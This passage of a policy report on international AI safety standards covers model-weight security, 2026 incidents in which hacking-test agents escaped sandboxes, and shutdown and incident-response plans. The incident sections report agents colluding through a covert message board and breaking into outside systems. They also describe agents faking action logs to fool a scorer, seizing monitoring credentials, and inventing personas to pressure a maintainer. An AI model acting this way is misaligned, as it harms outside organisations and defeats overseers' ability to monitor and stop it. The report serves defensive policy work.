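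### What developers and laws require now

Developers already accept that model weights need protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which analyses 12 companies' policies from 2025 or earlier, lists weight security as a common component. The companies differ over how much protection they promise. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security roughly between SL2 and SL4, depending on the model's capabilities, but did not commit the company to providing it.

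*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' written commitments against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 21% on measures meant to reduce risk, which include protection against theft. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards but rarely specified them in advance. The study did not inspect companies' actual defenses, so a company with excellent defenses and a vague document would have scored badly.

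The law adds security duties but leaves developers much of the choice about how to protect their models. The European Union's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the facilities that house them. A company that signs the accompanying Code of Practice must name the attackers its security should withstand, including insiders and non-state outsiders. That standard is close to RAND's SL3. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from it. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, including the part on securing unreleased weights, so a developer can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less.

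There is little independent evidence of which security level companies have reached. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that none met SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, put frontier developers broadly at SL3. Neither estimate is an audit. The newsletter also describes an incident that casts some doubt on its estimate. In April 2026, unauthorised users reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but RAND expects an SL3 company to hold its suppliers to the same security standard as itself. Even if frontier developers are at SL3, their weights lack reliable protection against state hackers.

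### Would SL5 cost too much?

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force hopes to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. One objection is that isolated networks, signed code and constant supervision would slow research so much that a developer would fall behind.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an undated newsletter article, favors strong security but takes this objection seriously. It considers SL3 appropriate for the models of its time and argues that real assurance of safety would require SL5. But it advises even a safety-focused company against adopting SL5 unilaterally, partly because competition from less careful rivals would pressure the company to rush.

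That is a strong argument against acting alone, and it also supports a common standard, because if every leading developer accepted the same delay, none would lose its place as a result. The delay would still slow progress in medicine or science, and a developer outside the agreement could still pull ahead. No one knows how long the delay would be. Thiergart and colleagues do not estimate what their measures would cost, and the RAND experts disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration. Some insisted that a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggests that better software could ease the dispute by letting more staff use the weights without being able to copy them.

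Under the Task Force's approach, which is cheaper than adopting SL5 immediately, companies would build the parts that take longest now and keep the option of switching on full SL5 protection within six months. States could find it easier to agree on this preparation than on SL5 for every frontier model, especially if they required SL5 only for models with a few dangerous capabilities, to be chosen separately. But if a model turned out to be more capable than expected, its developer would have to stop work on it for up to six months or accept that a state could steal it in the meantime.

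### The nuclear model

States already protect nuclear material under a common standard that each applies at home. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, opened for signature in 1980, sorts civilian material into three categories by type and quantity. Two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium fall into Category I, the strictest, while smaller amounts fall into Category II if they exceed 500 grams and Category III if they exceed 15 grams.

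The required protection increases from Category III to Category I. When a shipper stores Category III material during international transport, it must control access to the area. Category II material also requires constant surveillance and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I, only people whose trustworthiness the state has checked may enter, and the guards must be in close contact with armed or other response forces. An amendment in force since 2016 extended the duty to protect to material used and stored within a country, and to nuclear facilities. The United States and China are parties to both the convention and the amendment.

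The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives more detailed advice in INFCIRC/225. The document recommends that each state define the threat its facilities must withstand, then license and inspect them itself. The advice is not binding on its own, but supplier countries have often written it into their nuclear trade agreements. IAEA experts review a country's physical protection only if that country invites them.

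This arrangement suits rivals because it gives them common categories without requiring either to admit the other's inspectors to its most sensitive sites. An AI version could set minimum security for each category of model and leave enforcement to national regulators. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar system within the United States, in which federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, borrowing from the Energy Department's nuclear categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Independent examiners would check the companies from inside.

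The comparison with nuclear security is weakest when it comes to what is being protected. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a given amount is equally dangerous in any country. A model's security category would depend on tests that might miss some of its abilities. Stolen plutonium also leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Police can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, but if they seized a stolen copy of a model, they might still not know how many others existed.

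The convention's exclusion of military material would also be a problem if applied to AI models. Plutonium in a warhead is physically separate from plutonium in a civilian store, but an army and a hospital can use the same model. If states could exempt any model with a military use, they might exempt all the best ones.

### A rival's weights as an intelligence target

The nuclear rules are also easier to agree on because no government wants terrorists or smugglers to obtain another country's plutonium. SL4 and SL5, however, protect against states, including those that would negotiate the standard. The American government may want Chinese weights to be hard for criminals to steal but easy for American spies, and the Chinese government may want American weights to be hard for criminals but easy for Chinese spies. Each could use a stolen model, or study it to learn what its rival can do.

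This objection is weak at SL3. A criminal group that stole Heron from a company in country A could use it to attack hospitals in country B, so both governments gain if the company keeps criminals out. The objection is much stronger at the top of the scale. A state does not need a treaty to defend its own companies from foreign spies. The treaty would add better protection for the other side's models, which an intelligence agency may not want.

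The United States could still benefit if China protected its models from American spies, because the same defences would hinder North Korean hackers. The United States might rather lose its own access than share it with them. But these defences would also make it harder to learn secretly whether China was keeping the rest of an agreement, so governments would need another way to check.

A state could also undermine the standard at home. RAND cautions that companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services act against organisations on their own soil. Belfield expected companies to need help from their own intelligence agencies to reach SL4 or SL5, which could give those agencies detailed knowledge of the defences. Rules for companies would therefore not determine what a government may do with a model in its own territory. SL3 is the easier minimum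 to negotiate, and each state has its own reasons to protect its companies beyond that level.

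## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents taking tests of their hacking skills broke into the real computers of several outside organisations. The testers had usually switched off some safeguards to see the most a model could do, so they relied on isolation to protect everyone else. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by breaking out of a closed environment, a testing firm left its environment online by mistake, and a British government institute gave its agents internet access on purpose.

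### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to get online. They also used it as a message board, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

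Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are estimates because the three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools for much of the reading.

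The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

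| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board; they advise that the test can continue |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes the software service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing |
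| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity eight days after the break-in began and connected it with Hugging Face a day later. But its staff had seen an agent reach the internet almost eight weeks before the July alert. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know what the message board meant.

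OpenAI blamed a combination of causes. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running on these tests.

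The agents gained nothing from the attack. Many had already worked out their flag through a shortcut, but expected the automatic scorer to reject it because they had not used the intended weakness. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

### The tests run by Irregular

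OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The tests involved environments supplied by Irregular, a company that assesses models' hacking skills for several developers. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

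In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

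Anthropic found these cases on 24 July, about three months after the earliest one in April. It told the organisations three days later. Neither of the two it could reach at first had detected the intrusion.

The first review also missed a case from January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A developer that has not searched as thoroughly cannot be confident that its own tests were harmless.

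According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told the company on 29 July that an OpenAI model had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The model found and used credentials for the site, but Irregular identified no damage beyond the site's own data. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026).

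Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the shared problem to a single test scenario with an unlucky company name, but that can't fully explain it because Anthropic's three cases came from three different scenarios. Irregular says such cases occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It found them hard to spot because permitted hacking exercises also produce records full of attacks.

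### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July, using seven models. It left internet access on so the agents could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used accounts in their names to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but said that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

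AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert about unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, up to three days after the behaviour began. Nobody was watching the tests themselves for misbehaviour. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI named several causes. Its instructions did not tell the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs an error led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

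Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so its rate was about 21%. This is far above Irregular's figure, but the two measure different things. AISI's agents had permission to go online, and some found accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left for them.

### What a common isolation standard could require

The security measures for model weights in the previous section mainly keep intruders out. These cases call for rules that assume the attacker is the AI agent being tested, which is already inside the system.

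| Requirement | What happened | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Test for any route to the internet before each run | Irregular's environment was online by mistake; OpenAI's had an indirect route | Strong: two independent failures |
| Limit credentials to one task | OpenAI's agents shared a credential and used it to gain administrator powers | One case |
| Keep separate runs apart | OpenAI's agents pooled discoveries; AISI's reused one another's accounts | Two cases |
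| Monitor tests live | OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all lacked effective live monitoring | Strong for the need; future reliability is inference |
| Name a person who can halt a run, and say when they must | OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alert; AISI stopped within an hour | Two cases; any particular deadline is inference |
| Give developer and tester one agreed description of the set-up | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access | Supported |
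| License outside testing firms | No case tested this | Inference |

A developer testing separation would have to try to reach the internet through every service the agent can use, and repeat the test whenever those services changed. OpenAI is now developing tools that use its own models to look for gaps in separation. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, so a standard could allow it if the tester justified it in advance and restricted which sites the agent could reach. Limiting the credentials an agent is given would do less to stop it from using other people's, since OpenAI's agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet.

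Some evidence supports live monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which examine an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after learning what to look for, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. Some records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of the record of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, apparently to fool the scorer, but had not disguised their reasoning. On 19 July, other agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. A standard should therefore keep both the records and the monitoring system out of the agents' reach.

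Someone at OpenAI could have halted the test on 27 June and decided not to. A rule therefore has to specify which signs require a halt, as well as who can order one. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing, so the activity could continue for an hour before staff pause it.

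That may be too slow, because on 11 July only 26 minutes passed between the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's secrets and an agent posting the stolen credentials for others to use. An automatic halt would be faster, and OpenAI wants to build one for severe cases. The incidents do not show how many harmless tests it would also interrupt.

The duties would have to apply to testers as well as developers. Mistakes by one testing firm with offices in Israel and the United States affected models from at least three companies, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). AISI was testing American models in Britain, and told OpenAI about its model's role on 3 August, six days after the alert. A national rule for developers might not cover a tester abroad. A common standard could require every tester to follow the same isolation rules and tell the developer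 by a set deadline, though the cases do not show what that deadline should be.

### Why biosafety levels do not transfer easily

Laboratories that handle microbes already match their precautions to the hazard. Biosafety level 1 is for microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill, while level 4, with sealed suits or cabinets, is for microbes such as the Ebola virus. The level also depends on what the laboratory plans to do with the microbe, but the laboratory can usually choose it before the sample arrives because doctors and researchers have seen what the microbe does to people.

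An AI developer has no such history for a new model. It runs dangerous tests to find out how dangerous the model is, so it must decide how strictly to isolate the model before it has the result. Training can also change the hazard. OpenAI found that the main model's predecessors had probed their surroundings more and more often during one training run.

The same model can also be much more dangerous in one test than in another. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when it added the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. Agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. Unlike a virus, an agent can also become more capable by using notes that another agent has left.

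A standard could avoid part of the problem by giving each new model a provisional level at least as strict as the one for the developer's most capable earlier model. OpenAI's new monitoring rule similarly covers all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rule should also set a minimum for weaker models, because the Claude models in Irregular's tests needed only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to get into real companies' systems.

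### Configuration errors or a warning about control?

Irregular's cases look most like configuration errors. The models had been told they were offline, and the real site they attacked had such poor security that Irregular thought most frontier models could have broken in. Anthropic likewise judged in July that its three cases were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

But a configuration error explains only how the models reached real systems, not why they kept going. Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that the company was real in all four of its runs, but it never stopped. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Anthropic expressed most concern about Mythos 5's recklessness in its later assessment, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude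 Cyber Incident*. The research model stopped by itself, which is encouraging, but one run is limited evidence.

Misconfiguration does not explain the OpenAI case well. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

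Whether this was a loss of control depends on how easily people could have stopped the agents, which were acting outside human direction. The agents became less active on 12 July, when many of their runs ended at once for reasons the investigators could not explain. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI shut down the model family's work by 23 July. The episode therefore fell short of a full loss of control, although for days OpenAI could not use its power to stop the agents because it did not know what they were doing.

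OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning. The evidence does not support that claim, because the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The agents also seem not to have been seeking harm. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. But an agent could still damage a hospital or a water utility simply because breaking in seemed useful for its task.

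An independent inquiry into causes would help to settle how much of the behaviour came from training. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed inquiries that would also judge whether a developer's fixes are likely to work. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but negotiators can agree on isolation standards before then. A careful check of the settings would probably have prevented Irregular's cases. However, OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the agents broke out, so a standard also needs enough barriers that the others still hold when one fails.

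## What should be done in the first hours and days after an accident?

When isolation fails, people have to stop the AI system, find everything it has reached and make sure it stays stopped. They need to settle most of the procedure beforehand, because whoever is on duty at night may have to make the first decisions. A shared procedure could build on NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), ten voluntary practices from the US agencies for technical standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity. The practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. This definition excludes an agent that a hacker has tricked into misbehaving, though staff would have to stop it just as fast.

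### A procedure in ten steps

1. Detect the incident. A monitor, an employee or a victim may notice it first, so the developer needs a staffed contact point for outsiders.
2. Classify it on a severity scale written in advance, according to what the agent can still reach and the harm it could do there.
3. Halt the run, including any other agents and timed jobs it has started.
4. Cut the network access of the machines involved. Leave them switched on if that is safe, because their memory may hold evidence that disappears with the power.
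5. Revoke every password, key and login session the agent held or could have read. Do this all at once, since an agent that keeps one administrator's password can create new accounts.
6. Find copies of the model, the agent's program and any instructions it has left for later agents.
7. Preserve the logs, the model weights and the test environment.
8. Warn the people affected and the authorities.
9. Restore the affected services from clean backups, starting with the essential ones.
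10. Decide whether the AI system may restart, and who must approve it.

Steps 3 to 5 should happen within minutes and almost together. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, which is a good reason to automate the early steps. The US agencies also recommend a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This is sensible because nobody can tell what an unwatched agent is doing.

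Staff also need proof that a halt has worked. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop order while a second agent keeps changing shipments through another service. Proof should therefore come from network or server records that the agents cannot alter.

Classifying an accident is difficult because developers and governments have not agreed on what counts as an emergency. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and the covert pursuit of a goal, but investigators may need days to confirm them. A common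 standard could start with facts that staff can check in minutes, such as whether the agent is on a system it had no permission to use, whether it is still running after a halt command, and whether a copy of the weights has left the facility.

A near-miss needs investigation even if there is nothing to contain. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

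### Accident or adversary?

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the work into four parts. Containment stops the incident by denying the AI what it runs on, such as data centres, networks and power. Threat neutralisation removes whatever could restart the incident. Recovery repairs the damage, including damage from the response itself. Resilience is preparation that makes control easier to regain and shutdowns less harmful, for example by securing food supplies and backup power.

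Responders have to complete neutralisation before they lift containment, because the agent may have left something behind. In Gruetzemacher's hypothetical example, an AI hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and revives the model once the authorities relax. A large model scattered this way would run very slowly. But agents in the British tests of July 2026 did find accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left.

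Gruetzemacher argues that accidental and adversarial incidents need different responses. In an accidental incident, AI systems may interact too quickly for people to follow, as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash. A circuit breaker, like those already used in stock exchanges and nuclear reactors, disconnects the systems automatically, and staff reset it once they have dealt with the cause. In an adversarial incident, the AI works against the people trying to stop it. Officials then escalate from isolating one system to disrupting whole networks, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

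The distinction is useful for deciding how long restrictions should last, but it is a poor guide in the first hour, when nobody knows what the agent is trying to do. OpenAI's agents fit neither description well because they got around barriers without seeming to seek harm. Gruetzemacher concedes that the framework does not explain how to tell the two kinds apart during detection. The framework is also designed for catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, which was not true of the 2026 test incidents. A more practical rule would be to begin every response with a fast, reversible disconnection and to treat the agent as an adversary as soon as it tries to get around the disconnection.

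### How the options differ

The developer's power to stop an accident depends mostly on who holds the model.

| Accident | Most useful early action | Who can take it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent is active on outside systems | Stop the model behind it and cancel stolen passwords | The developer, hosting companies and the systems' owners | Programs and accounts the agent has left behind |
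| Someone has stolen the weights | Trace where the thief could run them and warn likely targets | Police, and hosting companies if the thief rents chips | Every copy nobody finds |
| A hosted model turns out to have a dangerous ability | Block the dangerous use or withdraw the model | The developer | Answers that users have already received |
| A model with open weights turns out to have the same ability | Remove the official download and protect likely targets | Download sites, then everyone at risk | Every copy already downloaded |

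Suppose the dangerous ability is finding unknown flaws in hospital software. The developer of a hosted model could block such requests within an hour and restore the service once it had better filters. Customers would lose a useful tool in the meantime, as Anthropic's customers did for 18 days in June. If the weights were open, the developer couldn't block the requests, so hospitals would have to repair their software before an attacker found the flaws.

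Responders have the least information when weights are stolen. They may not know who has the copy or whether anyone is running it. If the thief rents chips, the hosting company can cut off the service, but a thief with a private data centre in an uncooperative country may be out of reach. If the thief publishes the weights, responders have only the options that exist for open weights.

### An agent on servers in three countries

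In a more difficult version of the escape by the imaginary model Heron, the developer is in country A. During an internal test, a Heron agent gets online and uses a customer's stolen account to rent one server in each of countries A, B and C. A small program on each server gets its instructions from Heron, which still runs in the developer's data centre. The agent has also installed an open-weight model on the server in C as a reserve, and has already entered the computers of a water utility in B.

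| Time after the alert | What happens | Authority for the act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | A monitor reports unexpected traffic and halts the test automatically | The developer's control of its own systems |
| 20 minutes | Staff find that the three servers are still using Heron and block the stolen account. The agent stops in A and B but switches to its reserve model in C | The developer's control of its own service |
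| 40 minutes | The developer calls the water utility, which cancels the stolen passwords, closes remote access and runs its pumps by hand | The utility's control of its own systems |
| 1 hour | The developer asks the hosting companies to isolate the servers and save their memory and disks. Those in A and B agree; the one in C wants an order from its own government | Hosting contracts in A and B |
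| 90 minutes | The developer informs country A's government, which asks country C for help | Country A's law; country C is free to refuse unless a treaty binds it |
| 5 hours | An authority in C orders the hosting company to isolate the last server | Country C's law |
| Day 2 | Investigators find a timed job on the server in B that would have started a new agent that night, and delete it | The hosting company's consent, or a court order in B |
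| Day 4 | Country C hands over a copy of its server's disk | Legal assistance between the two states |
| Day 5 | The utility restores remote access from a clean backup | The utility, under its regulator in B |

Country A needed another state's official help only to isolate the server in C and obtain the evidence from it. The utility was out of immediate danger after 40 minutes, before either had happened. Stopping Heron was not enough because the agent could carry on with another model. Cancelling the passwords protected the water supply, so the call to the utility should not wait until investigators understand the whole incident. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the American guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed, although one of the guidance's ten practices concerns coordination with affected parties.

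Country A cannot order a company in C to do anything. If A's officials hacked the server to stop the agent, they might violate C's law and sovereignty. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, is a partial solution. Each party must keep a contact point open around the clock and can ask another party to preserve computer data quickly. But the convention is for criminal investigations, and its offence of illegal access requires intent. Police could treat the break-in as a suspected crime at first, but they would have a weaker basis for using the convention once they learned that no person had intended it.

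China is not a party to the convention. Its agreement with the United States on legal assistance in criminal cases is also meant for gathering evidence and is a poor basis for an emergency shutdown. A common standard could require each state to give one office the power to isolate a server for up to 24 hours at another state's request, while a court considers the evidence. The time limit would reduce the damage if a state used a false alarm to disrupt a competitor.

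### Who could order a shutdown?

The developers that signed the Paris Declaration promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". The text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists restrictions and pauses alongside shutdowns as examples, so a mechanism that only limits a model might satisfy it. In the Heron incident, the promise would cover Heron but not the reserve model in C. It is less clear whether the promise would cover a copy of Heron that a cloud company ran for its own customers. A later agreement could settle this by requiring developers to include a shutdown clause in their contracts with cloud companies. To stop a stolen copy, governments would have to rely on the police and on their own powers over hosting companies.

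The declaration also does not specify who could order a developer to act. On 18 November, a panel convened by California's governor recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that an order would stay in force during an appeal and that independent specialists would test the procedure regularly. The panel acknowledged that it would be hard to disable models already running on outside servers.

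A "kill switch" could act at any layer of the technology that AI depends on, and *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes possible versions at each. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers want these switches even though it is still dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. A shutdown order should therefore name the system, the action required and when the order expires.

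Cutting power to data centres is a weak fallback in the United States. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They would also have to find the machines, which might keep running on on-site backup power, as data centres did in two recent cases after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware.

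States can organise these powers differently. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that China could build on the emergency management system it has used for other disasters since the early 2000s. Other countries mainly need to know which office can answer at night and give a hosting company a binding order.

### The damage from a broad shutdown

Gruetzemacher sorts containment into three classes. Class 0 disrupts at most one data centre. Class 1 restricts infrastructure more widely, for instance by closing cloud regions or parts of a network. Class 2 shuts down essential infrastructure such as power, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water.

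Gruetzemacher would use each class only when the harm from the incident is roughly as large as the damage the measure would do. That is a sensible start, but officials would also have to consider whether the alarm is real and whether the shutdown would work. They could order a shutdown if:

p × h × e > c

Here p is the probability that the threat is real, h is the harm if nobody intervened, e is the share of that harm the shutdown would prevent, and c is the cost of the shutdown. Suppose p is 10%, h is $10 billion and closing a cloud region would prevent half the harm. The expected benefit is 0.1 × $10 billion × 0.5, or $500 million. If the closure would cost hospitals, banks and shops $2 billion, officials should not order it. Isolating the 50 servers known to be involved might prevent only a fifth of the harm, for an expected benefit of $200 million, but might cost just $1 million.

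These figures are invented, and officials in a real emergency would be unsure of all of them. They could wait for better evidence about p, but e would fall as the agent spread. The formula can also justify extreme measures on weak evidence if someone assumes h is enormous. Gruetzemacher therefore requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but admits that officials may not be able to reach it quickly.

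*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what a state could do if an AI had already spread around the world, including a global internet shutdown, a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools. In principle, one state could attempt such measures alone, though Gruetzemacher notes that Vermeer considers a complete network shutdown particularly difficult. A shutdown would also cut communications that emergency workers need. Other countries would suffer much of the damage, so a common standard should at least require a state to consult them before taking any measure that would disable networks beyond its borders.

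### Who decides on a restart?

The decision to resume normal water service should be separate from the decision to restart the agent. The water utility should resume normal service as soon as its own systems are clean, even if the developer's investigation takes months. The developer should meet a stricter test before it runs the agent again.

Under the American practices, operators should check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before agents restart, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk. Gruetzemacher also suggests starting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until staff verify that the threat is gone. Leaders can weigh the risk against the company's needs, but they also suffer from delay and may not understand what went wrong, as happened when OpenAI resumed testing a few days before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

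A common standard could let a developer restart on its own authority after a near-miss. If outsiders had been harmed, the developer would need an independent examiner's report and its national regulator's approval. The affected state should see the evidence that the developer has fixed the fault, but it should not have a veto, because it could use one to hold back a rival's industry. The case for dividing authority this way rests mainly on incentives and on OpenAI's experience in July.

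### What exercises have tested

The US government held its first exercise on AI security incidents with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident and practised sharing information, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*.

RAND's exercises in 2025 simulated something closer to a full loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which a total of 50 participants, including current and former officials, played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The players learned only in the second round, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

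Before that, their preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If an AI agent had escaped, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks. They thought doing both would be very difficult. Some measures made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening critical infrastructure defences.

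Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything, but thought the government's ability to do so was poor. They also wanted a plan written before the crisis and a back channel to China. The sessions are good evidence of what experienced people would find missing, but they could not show whether a plan would work, because the players had none to try.

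AI companies are rehearsing too. OpenAI confirmed in October 2026 that its teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, according to *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* (Tom's Hardware). The article also mentions, without details, a start-up that paused testing after its kill switch failed to stop an agent.

Judging by their descriptions, all these exercises were discussions, so they could not show whether a shutdown mechanism would work or a hosting company would answer. Several states could instead run a technical exercise in which a harmless agent rents servers in each country and officials measure how long they take to isolate the last server. This took five hours in the Heron incident, and country C's decision took three and a half of those hours.

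## When should one government warn another, and what should it say?

A government can warn another only about incidents it knows of, so a warning system needs the two steps Paul Triolo described. Developers report incidents to their own government, and governments tell each other about incidents above an agreed threshold. Several governments have begun the first step for AI, but none of the agreements described earlier sets such a threshold. States have had rules for warning one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks for decades, but have followed them unevenly.

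### What developers must report at home

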